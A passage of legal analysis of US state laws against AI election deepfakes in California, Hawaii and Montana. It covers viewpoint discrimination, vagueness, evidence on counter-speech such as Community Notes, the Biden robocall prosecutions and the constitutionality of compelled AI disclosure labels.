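Mendez thought the resemblance was too loose. AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely, and the harm could be to a candidate's electoral prospects instead of their reputation. Unlike fraud, it did not require anyone to rely on the fake or suffer an injury. He also used *Wasden* against the state. In that case, the Ninth Circuit had said that exceptions to the First Amendment typically require proof of a specific harm or of a material benefit to the speaker, and AB 2839 did not require a plaintiff to prove either.

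Mendez thought AB 2839 differed most from the older laws in who could sue. Only the person whose reputation suffered can sue for defamation, but any viewer could sue under AB 2839, even one who had immediately recognized the fake. He thought this created a real risk of malicious lawsuits that would discourage protected speech. Even the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which filed a brief supporting California, conceded that the law was broader than laws against impersonating officials or misappropriating a person's likeness.

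This is a strong objection to AB 2839. A legislature could easily meet it by letting only the harmed candidate sue, one of the narrower options Mendez suggested, but the viewpoint objection would remain.

### Vagueness and severability

A law is unconstitutionally vague under the Fourteenth Amendment if it fails to give people fair notice of what it forbids or leaves officials too free to decide whom to pursue. Mendez had not needed to consider vagueness in 2024. In the final judgment, he held that AB 2839 was vague because nobody could say in advance what was likely to harm a candidate's prospects. His example was a satirical AI video of a candidate calling for open borders and amnesty for undocumented immigrants. The video might please the candidate's base and offend everyone else.

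One of California's own examples has the same difficulty. During the 2024 Republican primaries, Ron DeSantis's campaign posted fake images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, a leading figure in the federal response to COVID-19. The campaign presumably meant the images to hurt Trump with Republican primary voters, but other voters might have thought better of him after seeing them.

The state replied that the malice requirement gave speakers fair notice, since people know whether they have faked a video. Speakers do know that, but it doesn't let them predict whether the video will reduce the candidate's votes.

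California also had trouble saying how the law applied to clip (a), the Harris parody. In 2024 it told the court that a voter could have concluded the video was real. In its 2025 brief it argued that the law did not generally cover parody, because reasonable viewers do not take parody literally. At the August 2025 hearing, its lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the clip. Mendez treated this as evidence that the law's scope was indeterminate, which seems fair, since the video had prompted the lawsuit.

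The last question was severability, or whether part of the law could survive without the rest. In 2024 Mendez had left one rule in force, which required audio-only media to carry spoken disclosures at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes. In 2025 he struck that rule down too, because it was part of the exemption for candidates who portray themselves, so it singled out certain speakers.

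California offered to drop the font-size rule for labels on satire. The rule made the label so large that Mendez thought it would "kill the joke", but he rejected this offer too. Without the ban, the law would have required labels on satire but not on serious deception.

### The appeal that leaves AB 2839 out

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently barred the state from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. The temporary injunction from 2024 was not limited to specific parties. Under the final order, California could in principle still enforce the law against another satirist, who would have to bring a new case.

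California did not appeal the 2024 injunction. The appeal it filed on September 19, 2025 concerns AB 2655, the companion law on platforms, but is easy to mistake for a challenge to the AB 2839 judgment because the court had combined four lawsuits about the two laws. Every issue listed in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), filed for the plaintiffs, concerns AB 2655, and Liberty Legal Foundation states that the validity of AB 2839 is not at issue. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists no ruling by the Ninth Circuit.

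The Ninth Circuit might still consider the viewpoint question. AB 2655 uses the same tests of likely harm to a candidate and of confidence in the election outcome. Alliance Defending Freedom argues that these tests are viewpoint-based, which it offers as an additional reason to uphold the injunction against the law. The judges could avoid the question by deciding the case under Section 230 alone. If they address it, their ruling will bind federal district courts in nine western states, including Montana.

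### Pride flags in Montana

In the spring of 2026, a Montana political committee called Accountability in State Government mailed flyers with doctored photographs that showed political figures holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges. The committee's treasurer is Dan Bartel, a former Republican state legislator. Jennifer Carlson, a Republican state representative, complained to the commissioner of political practices that the committee's flyer was intended "to injure the reputation of the candidate or otherwise deceive a voter" (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*).

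Carlson was one of three candidates who complained, according to AI Challenge Watch. The commissioner, Christopher Gallus, wrote to the committee that he was investigating and gave it a deadline to respond. The committee and Bartel sued on May 6.

Montana's 2025 law, SB 25, applies to anyone who, within 60 days of voting, sponsors or distributes an election communication that they knew or should have known is a deepfake. "Should have known" is a looser standard than AB 2839's malice requirement because it covers people who were careless. SB 25 is milder in other respects. It exempts satire and parody, and Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, describes it as a law that required disclosures.

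On August 20, the day before the court hearing, Gallus dismissed the complaints because he found the flyers "humorous or outlandish" enough to count as satire. The satire exemption had protected the committee, but only four months after Carlson complained. Judge Susan Watters held that the case could continue. According to Lutey, Watters thought the committee had legitimate reasons to fear enforcement, given the complaints during the primary and Gallus's response to them. The committee was planning more AI-generated ads for the general election.

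In her September 16 order, Watters found that SB 25 was content-based and viewpoint-based and probably could not survive strict scrutiny. The law's definition covered synthetic media created "with the intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party. It had no equivalent phrase for media intended to improve a reputation.

The flyers show why an injury test is hard to apply neutrally. A photograph of a candidate holding a pride flag hurts the candidate only among voters who dislike what the flag stands for, and other voters may regard it as a compliment. An official enforcing the law therefore has to judge how voters feel about a political symbol. Treating the parties equally would not have solved this problem, since Bartel and Carlson are both Republicans.

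Montana may be able to argue, as California could not, that its law also covers flattering deepfakes. Carlson's complaint seems to follow the statute's wording, and the phrase "or otherwise deceive a voter" is broad enough to include them. Watters's finding is preliminary, but it extends the viewpoint objection from a ban to a disclosure law, so a state cannot assume that allowing labeled deepfakes will avoid it.

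### How the states can reply

The California Attorney General conceded that AB 2839 was content-based. The brief does not discuss viewpoint, but it contains the material for a fairly strong defense.

Its central argument was that the law did not make the government an arbiter of truth. A court had to decide whether the candidate had said the words on the recording, not whether the candidate was honest or a policy would work, and that test is the same for every party. This answers much of Mendez's concern in 2024 about letting the state judge political truth, but it does not answer the viewpoint objection. Even after a plaintiff had shown that a video was fake, liability still depended on whether the video helped or hurt the candidate.

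California also argued that satire is not "an authentic record". In its view, the law would not cover a video of Trump as Superman or Newsom as the first man on the moon, because a reasonable person would not believe either. The state took this test from defamation law, where courts ask whether a reasonable reader could have been misled, not whether some readers were.

Mendez rejected the argument because ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and because the cloned voices made the videos seem authentic. California's reading of the definition is stronger, since a reasonable-person test is meant to disregard unusually credulous viewers. But the law also exempted labeled satire, which suggests legislators expected the definition to cover at least some satire.

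The reply about harm is harder to dismiss, because defamation law also punishes only damaging falsehoods. A candidate cannot sue for defamation over a false report of a heroic rescue, yet courts do not strike down defamation law as viewpoint-based. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court allowed a legislature to single out part of an unprotected category of speech for the same reason that the whole category is punishable. One of its examples was the federal law against threatening the president. California could argue that it singled out damaging fakes because damage is what makes a lie punishable.

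This is a good argument for a law against fake confessions, but it does not justify the rest of AB 2839. California said it wanted to protect voters from deception, and a fake rescue deceives voters as much as a fake bribe does. Harm to "electoral prospects" also differs from the harms on Breyer's list in *Alvarez*. A candidate's prospects suffer whenever speech, including truthful criticism, persuades voters to support someone else.

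The finding of viewpoint discrimination is strongest for the provisions on confidence in elections, because they punished fakes on only one side of the public question of whether an election was sound. They banned a fake video in which an elections official admits that the voting machines are insecure, but allowed one in which the official vouches for machines that really are insecure. The finding is weakest for the part of the law about reputation, which came closest to defamation.

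### A law against flattering fakes as well

A legislature could drop the harm test and cover every realistic fake of a candidate, whether flattering or damaging. This should end the viewpoint discrimination, and it would remove the vague question of what is likely to lose a candidate votes. In a facial challenge, the court would also have to consider the law's valid applications, because *Iancu* would no longer make them irrelevant.

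The law would still be content-based because it would apply only to depictions of candidates, so it would have to pass strict scrutiny. In one respect it would be harder to defend than AB 2839, because it would cover more speech, much of it harmless. A supporter who makes the crowd at a rally look larger would be liable, as would the maker of clip (c). The law would also lack the connection to harm that both Kennedy and Breyer looked for in *Alvarez*. Extending it to fakes of everyone would meet the objection in *Grimmett*. But Mendez's first order treated the distinction between true and false speech as content-based in itself, so on his view strict scrutiny would still apply.

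It seems better to keep a harm requirement and define the harm without regard to which candidate benefits. A recording that gives the wrong election date harms the voters who believe it, whichever candidate they support. The same is true of clip (b) to the extent that it misled listeners about how voting works. A law limited to such recordings might still face strict scrutiny, as Minnesota's ban on lies about voting did, but a challenger would have trouble calling it viewpoint-based.

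Maryland's ban partly follows this approach, because the harm it requires is not harm to a candidate. But the ban does not define "harm." If the term includes being persuaded to vote for the wrong candidate, the state will face much the same vagueness argument that succeeded against California.

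## Whether fact-checking, education or older laws would do as well

Federal judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191, even though it treated flattering and damaging fakes of candidates almost alike. She thought that fact-checking, voter education and existing laws could protect Hawaii's elections while restricting less speech. That claim is partly factual, and the research supports it better for most of a campaign than for the last few days.

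### Hawaii's Act 191

Governor Josh Green signed the Act in July 2024. According to the US District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Act prohibited people from recklessly distributing certain advertisements that realistically showed someone saying or doing something that never happened. The ban applied only if the distributor also disregarded the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing how people voted. The Act covered media made with AI or any other "digital technology", a term it did not define. Almost any communication for or against a candidate or ballot measure counted as an advertisement, apart from items such as bumper stickers. The state's lawyer conceded that the Act applied to private messages, even those that only one person saw.

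Hawaii's rules on deceptive election deepfakes applied from February of every even-numbered year until the general election. A first offense was normally a petty misdemeanor, but an intent to cause violence made it a felony. The person depicted could sue for damages, as could any organization representing voters likely to be deceived. Speakers could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer. On a video, it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as the largest text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* notes that anyone who altered existing footage also had to cite the original.

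The Babylon Bee, a satirical website that had also challenged California's ban, sued in June 2025 with Dawn O'Brien, a Honolulu resident who posts about politics. O'Brien wanted to publish AI-generated images of Green holding signs such as "Free speech is cancelled". Neither plaintiff would add the disclaimer. Park ruled for them on January 30, 2026, three days before the Act was due to apply to that year's election. Hawaii did not appeal, and in May it agreed to pay more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii* (2025).

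Unlike the California judge, John Mendez, Park found no viewpoint discrimination in the text of the law, because the Act covered any change in voting behavior, including one that helped the candidate. She did expect one-sided enforcement, because candidates would not sue over fakes that won them votes. The Act was still content-based, so it had to pass strict scrutiny. Park accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in election integrity, so the main question was whether the state could have protected that interest while restricting speech less.

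### Who has to prove what

Under strict scrutiny, a challenger only has to name a plausible alternative that restricts less speech. The government must then prove that the alternative would be less effective. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a federal rule that had led most cable operators to confine sexual channels to late-night hours. The government had not proved that letting each household block the channels on request would be ineffective.

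A state cannot justify restricting speech merely because the alternatives would cost more. Judge Park quoted the Supreme Court's statement that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency", and Judge Mendez wrote that California had to show more than that its chosen approach was easier. Neither judge found any sign that legislators had seriously considered the alternatives before restricting speech.

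Hawaii's own arguments made its burden harder to meet. It accepted that less restrictive alternatives existed and said only that they would work less well. In defending the Act's scope, it also said that much of what the Act restricted was unprotected defamation. That helped show that the Act had valid applications, but it also suggested that Hawaii could rely on its existing defamation law. Any state that limits a deepfake law to unprotected speech must likewise show what the older law misses or why it works too slowly. Hawaii offered no evidence on either point.

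The burden is on the state, so much depends on its experts. In Minnesota, the state's expert, Professor Hancock, relied too heavily on AI in preparing a declaration that contained fake citations, and the court refused to let him replace it. Goldman (2025), in *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota’s Anti-“Deepfakes” Law*, notes that this ruling did not affect the outcome at that stage, since the court declined to block the law anyway.

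### The rival experts

California and Hawaii both relied on R. Michael Alvarez, a political scientist at Caltech. He argued that political deepfakes are realistic and spread too fast for corrections to catch up. He also called them "sticky", meaning they keep influencing people who have learned they are fake. In Hawaii, the plaintiffs' expert, Christopher Lucas, replied that written misinformation can also be convincing and sticky, and can also spread fast. He added that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces the spread of false posts.

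Park's finding that counter-speech was viable "[d]espite the competing evidence" is a weak part of her ruling. She decided the case on summary judgment, without a trial, and had acknowledged that a court at that stage does not weigh evidence. If the experts' disagreement mattered to the result, she should arguably have held a trial on it.

The experts were closer to agreeing on education. Alvarez agreed that people with stronger media literacy are better at identifying deepfakes. His main reservation was that teaching those skills to the electorate would take more resources than a ban. Park treated this as an argument about cost, but Alvarez had conceded only that education helps, not that it works as well as a ban.

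Park's argument from existing law was stronger. Hawaii already punishes people who knowingly spread false information about the time, date, place or means of voting, or about a candidate's withdrawal. The state barely responded when the plaintiffs pointed this out. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a speech restriction fails if the state doesn't show that existing laws are insufficient, so Hawaii would probably have lost even if Park had accepted everything in Alvarez about counter-speech.

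One court may strike down a deepfake law because that older statute would do as well, even though another court might strike down the statute too, as the Eighth Circuit's ruling against Minnesota's law on lies about voting suggests.

### Whether deepfakes deceive more than other lies

The most detailed criticism of Alvarez's evidence comes from the California case. *Declaration of John W. Ayers*, by the plaintiffs' expert, a public health researcher at UC San Diego, points out that Alvarez cited only three studies that directly tested the effects of political deepfakes. All three were experiments, and none measured how anyone voted.

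The strongest of the three studies is by Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025). Lucas also testified in Hawaii, and Alvarez relied on the study too. The researchers presented invented scandals about politicians, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, to more than 5,000 Americans as a deepfake video, an audio recording or text. By Ayers's calculation, 42% of those who saw the video did not think it was fake, compared with 44% for audio and 42% for text. Respondents also rated Warren from 0 to 100. Her average was 41.9 after the video, 42.4 after the audio and 42.7 after the text, and the differences were not statistically significant.

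This result supports Lucas's claim that deepfakes are no more deceptive than other formats. That comparison matters legally. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state had not restricted other media with similar effects. But about four in ten viewers in the study failed to recognize the fake, so it does not show that deepfakes are harmless. The researchers also ran the experiment in 2020, when deepfake tools were much cruder than those anyone can use now.

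Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw the whole video, which reveals the trick, and others saw only a deceptive clip. Those who saw the clip were no more likely to believe that Obama had ever used the insult, but they were more likely to say they did not know. Ayers objects that "I don't know" is the correct answer, because nobody can know everything Obama has said in private. He is right about that question, but a voter who does not know whether a candidate took a bribe may well choose someone else.

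The third study, by Dobber and colleagues (2020), used a fake video of a Dutch Christian Democrat joking about the crucifixion. On a seven-point scale, viewers rated the politician 4.31 on average, compared with 4.62 in the control group. Ratings of his party did not change. Ayers considers the effect minimal because the average stayed above the neutral point of 4. That seems too dismissive, because a drop of 0.3 points could matter in a close race wherever the average ends up.

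Ayers also found no study that compared how long deepfakes and other misinformation influence people. Later experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky give some support to the idea that the influence of deepfakes persists. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other misconduct, and many who had been warned it was fake still relied on it when judging guilt. The experiments did not involve candidates or votes, but the video closely resembles clip (c), the fake confession.

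### How many deepfakes go unanswered

Counts of election deepfakes are hard to interpret because many of the fakes deceive nobody. The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases from elections in 2024 and found no deceptive intent in half of them. The count of 164 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads in the 2026 midterm cycle likewise doesn't show how many were deceptive.

Ayers tried to measure how often other people respond to deepfakes with counter-speech. He used the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which researchers compile from social media and news reports. On April 24, 2025, it had 1,188 entries, which he reduced to 656 distinct posts by removing duplicates and broken links. He reports that 94.1% of these posts either had some form of counter-speech or fell outside California's laws.

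That figure combines posts that had counter-speech with posts that fell outside the laws. Only 406 posts, or 61.9%, had counter-speech. Most of the other 250 fell outside the laws, for example because they did not depict a covered person or no reasonable viewer would believe them. About 39 posts were covered by the laws and had no counter-speech. Ayers did not work out how many of the 406 posts with counter-speech the laws covered, so his figures do not show what share of the covered deepfakes had counter-speech.

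Ayers also defined counter-speech generously. He counted a post if its author disclosed the fake, a platform or its users attached a fact-check, or a single commenter questioned it. He also counted it if X's chatbot, Grok, identified the fake when he asked in 2025, even if the post was much older. None of this shows that viewers saw a correction in time. The database also cannot include deepfakes that nobody has detected, so it probably makes counter-speech look more successful than it is.

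### Whether corrections arrive in time

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence concerned Community Notes, a feature of X through which users propose context for misleading posts. A note appears publicly once enough contributors with differing perspectives rate it helpful. Published notes are usually reliable. Ayers cites a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. He also cites a study of 1,810 Americans, who trusted notes that explained the error about 4.8 percentage points more than simple misinformation flags.

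Notes also reduce sharing once they appear. Renault and colleagues (2024) analyzed about 285,000 notes and found that adding one to a post cut reposts by 49.1% and made its author 80% more likely to delete it. Ayers gives these figures but omits the researchers' further conclusion that notes may appear too slowly to substantially reduce the spread of misleading posts.

Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over the whole life of the post, evidently because most of the reposting had happened before the note appeared. Notes therefore reduce reposting much less than the first figure suggests, and they don't help people who saw the post earlier and never return to it.

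This delay may not matter much for a deepfake that appears in June, because the candidate has months to respond and reporters can establish where the recording came from. Act 191 applied for about nine months of an election year and California's ban for 120 days before an election, so both laws covered long periods in which counter-speech had a reasonable chance of working.

Clip (c) appears two days before the election. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomes Park's decision and traces the idea of counter-speech to *Whitney v. California* (1927), where Justice Louis Brandeis recommended more speech as the remedy "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. Park did not discuss this condition, although Alvarez raised it directly in his argument about speed.

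Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake audio recording appeared in which the party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both denied it, and fact-checkers found signs of manipulation, but the recording had appeared during a legally required pause in campaigning. Šimečka's party came second. Nobody has shown that the recording caused the result, so the case is better evidence of how little time there can be to correct a fake before a vote than of the harm a fake can do.

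The courts' assumption is therefore weakest for clip (c). A ban might not work better, because a lawsuit is also unlikely to finish in two days. A ban would help mainly by deterring people from making such a clip. It might deter a campaign consultant with a reputation and assets to lose, but probably not an anonymous account or a foreign government.

### What older laws did about the robocall

Clip (b), the Biden robocall, tested the older laws. The plaintiffs in Hawaii cited it as a harm that other laws already addressed. Investigators found the political consultant responsible, Steve Kramer, but the results were mixed.

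The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, acted fastest. In February 2024, within weeks of the calls, it declared that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law that restricts robocalls. In September it fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, which showed a local Democrat's number. Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

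New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls but said he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers also argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. A jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025.

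In March 2024, the League of Women Voters and several New Hampshire voters sued Kramer and the companies involved in the calls. They relied on the robocall law and on the federal Voting Rights Act, which prohibits intimidating, threatening or coercing voters. The Justice Department also argued that deceptive robocalls can violate the Voting Rights Act. That reading would apply nationwide, however the caller made the recording.

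An acquittal does not show that a law is inadequate, since juries should acquit when the state fails to prove its case. But the law that produced the largest penalty dealt with caller ID, not with the imitation of Biden's voice or the advice to stay home. If Kramer had posted the same recording on X, the FCC could not have fined him. So the robocall supports the courts' view for telephone calls, but not for deepfakes in general.

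### The narrower drafts

Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suggested three narrower versions of AB 2839, the state's law against election deepfakes, that might stay within the traditional exceptions to the First Amendment. These versions would cover quite different content.

| Draft | Clip (a), Harris parody | Clip (b), Biden robocall | Clip (c), fake confession |
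|---|---|---|---|
| Covers only demonstrably false facts, such as the time, date, place or manner of voting | No | Possibly | No |
| Covers only false speech that causes a legally recognized harm, such as actual voter interference, coercion or intimidation | No | Yes, with proof that it kept someone from voting | Probably not |
| Lets only candidates sue, if unprotected false speech actually harmed them | No | Probably not | Yes, but usually after the election |

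None of the three would restrict the Harris parody, which is a considerable improvement on AB 2839. But none would help the person in the nudified photograph (clip (d)), who is not a candidate and has to rely on other laws.

A law limited to voting procedures would be the easiest to apply, because election officials can immediately check the true date or place. But it would cover few of the deepfakes that worry legislators, and a careful deceiver could avoid it. The robocall did not give a wrong date, so a court would have to decide whether its advice implied a false statement about how voting works. Hawaii's statute already covers much of the same conduct, so a new law might add little.

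The draft that requires actual interference would be easier to defend as a law against harm, but much harder to enforce, since a prosecutor would have to find a voter who stayed home because of the call. It also wouldn't cover most deepfakes, because they try to persuade people to vote differently, which is not interference. If courts treated a vote changed by a lie as interference, the draft would be nearly as broad as the law Mendez struck down.

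Limiting lawsuits to injured candidates would be most effective against clip (c), and it would prevent hostile viewers from suing. It would also add the least to existing law, since candidates can already sue for defamation. A legislature could make the remedy more useful by requiring quick hearings or setting a fixed amount of damages. Even so, American courts rarely order a speaker to stop an alleged libel before ruling on the merits, so most candidates would receive damages only after the election.

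Brandeis thought more speech was the remedy for falsehood only if there was time for it, so a state could instead write a law that covers only realistic fakes that someone knowingly publishes in the last few days of a campaign. That would restrict less speech than the last-minute ban on all false statements that Volokh thinks courts might accept. The state would still need evidence that late deepfakes mislead voters and that corrections fail to reach them. A period short enough to satisfy a court would also begin after many people had already voted early.

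## When the government can require a label

A legislature that cannot ban deepfakes may instead require people to label them. In his 2024 order against AB 2839, California's election deepfake ban, Judge Mendez named labels among the less restrictive options. He thought a label rule "could pass constitutional muster" if it was narrow enough. But federal judges have since ruled against label requirements in California, Hawaii and Montana.

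A disclosure law burdens some speakers more than others. A label weakens a satirist's joke somewhat, but it ruins the deception in clip (c), the fake confession, so for that clip's maker the law works like a ban. A label hardly helps the victim in clip (d), because a nudified photograph humiliates the person in it even when everyone knows it is fake.

Label requirements raise a constitutional problem because a label is also speech. A law that makes people say something they would have left out changes their message, and the Supreme Court treats compelled speech as seriously as compelled silence. Courts normally consider such a law content-based and apply strict scrutiny. The two main exceptions are for required disclosures of facts about goods and services and of who paid for campaign advertising.

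### Warnings on things for sale

The first exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device, promising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but not mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that information because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about his own terms. CHLPI, a health law center at Harvard, summarizes the case's test as requiring that the required disclosure be purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a government interest, and not unduly burdensome.

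The Court read this exception narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The majority held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services instead of the centers' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. California had also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they were unlicensed, including in their advertising. The majority rejected this requirement too, even though the disclosure was factual, because it thought California had shown no real need for it and had made it too burdensome. An unlicensed center's billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed 29 more words, in as many as 13 languages.

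Size alone can also make a label invalid. San Francisco required health warnings to fill 20% of certain advertisements for sugary drinks, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against the city in *American Beverage Assn. v. City and County of San Francisco* (2019). According to Arnold & Porter's *Speak for Yourself* (2019), the majority found the warning unduly burdensome whether or not it was factual, and cited expert evidence that a warning half that size could have achieved the city's aims.

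States can rarely use *Zauderer* to require labels on election deepfakes, because it covers commercial speech. Courts usually define that as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. In close cases, they ask whether the speech is an advertisement, refers to a particular product and has an economic motive. Campaign advertisements are meant to win votes, and Kohls's Harris parody (clip (a)) did not offer anything for sale. California did not argue that it was commercial. The exception may shrink further, since Justice Clarence Thomas has written that the Court "should reconsider *Zauderer*", as the think tank AEI notes.

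### Fundraisers, leaflets and campaign advertisements

*Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) is the main obstacle to laws that require factual statements outside commercial speech. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past collections had actually gone to charity. The state argued that the law compelled only facts. The Supreme Court replied that compelled facts burden speech as compelled opinions do, and that a donor who heard a low figure might hang up before the fundraiser could explain it. The state could publish the figures itself. But the Court also suggested that the state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals, so the decision does not rule out every short factual disclosure.

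*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) concerned a requirement that authors identify themselves. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 for omitting her name and address. The Supreme Court ruled for her, holding that authors may have good reasons to stay anonymous and that Ohio could pursue fraud more directly.

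In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), however, eight justices upheld a disclaimer requirement for political advertising. The case is best known for allowing corporations to spend money on elections, but the group that brought it also challenged a federal rule requiring televised advertisements to include a spoken statement of who was responsible for them and to display text on screen for at least four seconds. The Court applied exacting scrutiny and accepted that voters should know who is speaking to them about a candidate shortly before an election.

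In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit declined to extend that reasoning to transparency laws in general. California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and on how they handled posts in each. The state called this a transparency measure about a product. The court thought the reports would reveal a company's opinions on disputed political questions, and held that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny.

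| Who has to speak | What the law makes them state | Test the court used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer advertising services (*Zauderer*) | That clients may owe costs | Reasonable relation, no undue burden | Upheld |
| Sponsors of televised election advertisements (*Citizens United*) | Who is responsible for the advertisement | Exacting scrutiny | Upheld |
| The author of a leaflet (*McIntyre*) | Name and address | "Exacting scrutiny", but in a form close to strict scrutiny | Struck down |
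| Professional fundraisers (*Riley*) | Share of past collections that reached charities | Strict scrutiny, in substance | Struck down |
| Social media companies (*X Corp.*) | How they define and handle disputed content | Strict scrutiny | Probably invalid |

An AI label on a campaign advertisement does not fit any row exactly. The speaker is the same as in *Citizens United*, but the label describes how the advertisement was made, while the federal disclaimer in that case described who was behind it. A label such as "made with AI" also reveals much less about the speaker's opinions than the reports in *X Corp.* did. The main unresolved question about these laws is which comparison matters more.

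### The label in *Kohls v. Bonta*

AB 2839 required satire to carry the label "This ____ has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", with the kind of media in the blank. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (Chavez-Ochoa, Widmalm-Delphonse, Scruggs and colleagues, 2025) quotes the formatting rules. On a video, the label had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters that were easy to read and at least as large as the largest other text.

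The size of the label depended on the creator's design. A video without captions needed only a readable label, but one that opened with a title in huge letters needed an eleven-word label in letters just as large. Mendez found that the label would cover the entire frame of Kohls's video. In 2024 he held that the requirement failed even the milder tests, because it was unduly burdensome under *NIFLA* and not narrowly tailored under exacting scrutiny.

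In his final judgment, Mendez applied strict scrutiny, partly because satire is creative work and any words the state prescribes become part of it. That is a good reason not to apply campaign finance rules to parody. His other reason was that transparency laws that compel speech face strict rather than exacting scrutiny, for which he cited *Riley*, *NIFLA* and *X Corp.* This seems wrong when stated so broadly. The Supreme Court upheld compelled disclaimers under exacting scrutiny in *Citizens United*, and Mendez's 2024 order had drawn on *Smith v. Helzer* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit applied that test to disclosures in political advertising.

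The plaintiffs' own evidence complicates Mendez's conclusion that a label would "kill the joke". Kohls had voluntarily labeled nearly all his videos as parody. Donald Trump had once shared a Babylon Bee headline about Twitter shutting down to slow negative news about Joe Biden, apparently believing it. A label can therefore do a satirist fairly little harm and tell some viewers something they need to know. But Kohls chose the word "parody" and put it in his titles, whereas the state would have required a label over the picture saying that he had "manipulated" something. Under *Riley*, courts presume that speakers know better than the government how to make their point.

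Mendez concluded that deleting the size rule would not save the label, because a requirement that singled out satire would not really advance the state's interest. He did not have to decide whether a smaller label would otherwise be constitutional, a question the plaintiffs had not addressed. His judgment leaves open whether California could require a small label on every realistic election deepfake, though under his reasoning that rule would also face strict scrutiny.

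### The same label on three pieces of media

California's AB 2355 prescribes eight words: "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." Their burden varies greatly with the medium and the speaker.

Suppose first that someone posts a 15-second parody made for phones. The eight-word label would be a minor nuisance in small type along the bottom. Reading it aloud would take about four seconds, more than a quarter of the video. Under AB 2839's size rule, the label could fill the screen, which Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, considers an especially serious problem on mobile devices. The creator isn't selling anything or spending money on a campaign, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. A state would almost certainly lose if it required the large label or the spoken one. It could also lose if it required only small type, unless it proved that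 fact-checks and other counter-speech would not work as well.

A campaign committee's 30-second television advertisement is a much better case for the state. Committees already state who paid for their advertisements, and adding a four-second label would take up about 13% of the time. In *Citizens United*, two of the group's advertisements lasted only ten seconds, and the Court still upheld the four-second disclaimer. It is less clear whether exacting scrutiny applies to a statement about AI. If the advertisement makes an opponent appear to say something they never said, the label informs viewers that the opponent is not the one speaking, which is close to the interest the Court accepted. That argument is much weaker if the committee used AI only to generate an image of a sunset.

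The last case is an anonymous meme that shows a fake picture of a candidate under a caption in large capitals. Small type would again be tolerable, but a label as large as the caption would ruin the image. The label would also wrongly call the meme an "ad", though nobody paid to place it. *McIntyre* does not directly protect the author from having to disclose the use of AI, because doing so does not reveal a name. If a state applies rules like Colorado's and Utah's to private individuals, *McIntyre* is a more serious problem, because those rules require a statement of who made the deepfake.

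### Three designs and their legal risks

States have mainly tried three designs. They differ in whom they cover and in what triggers the label.

| Design | Example | Main legal weakness | What courts have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid advertising by campaigns | California's AB 2355 | Exacting scrutiny may not cover statements about how someone made an advertisement | The California lawsuits over AB 2839 and AB 2655 did not test it |
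| Any speaker | Hawaii's Act 191; the satire label in AB 2839 | Reaches satire and private individuals | Struck down in both states |
| Only negative content | Montana's SB 25 | Viewpoint discrimination | Blocked for the plaintiffs while the case continues |

AB 2355 carries the least constitutional risk. It applies only to committees, the legal term for campaigns and other groups that raise or spend more than a set amount on elections. It covers AI content that a reasonable person would take for authentic, as well as alterations that would give viewers a fundamentally different understanding of the original. The state's campaign finance agency enforces it, so viewers cannot sue for damages. These limits avoid most of the problems Mendez found in AB 2839. AB 2355 could still be struck down, because it compels political speech and a judge who followed his reading of *X Corp.* would apply strict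 scrutiny.

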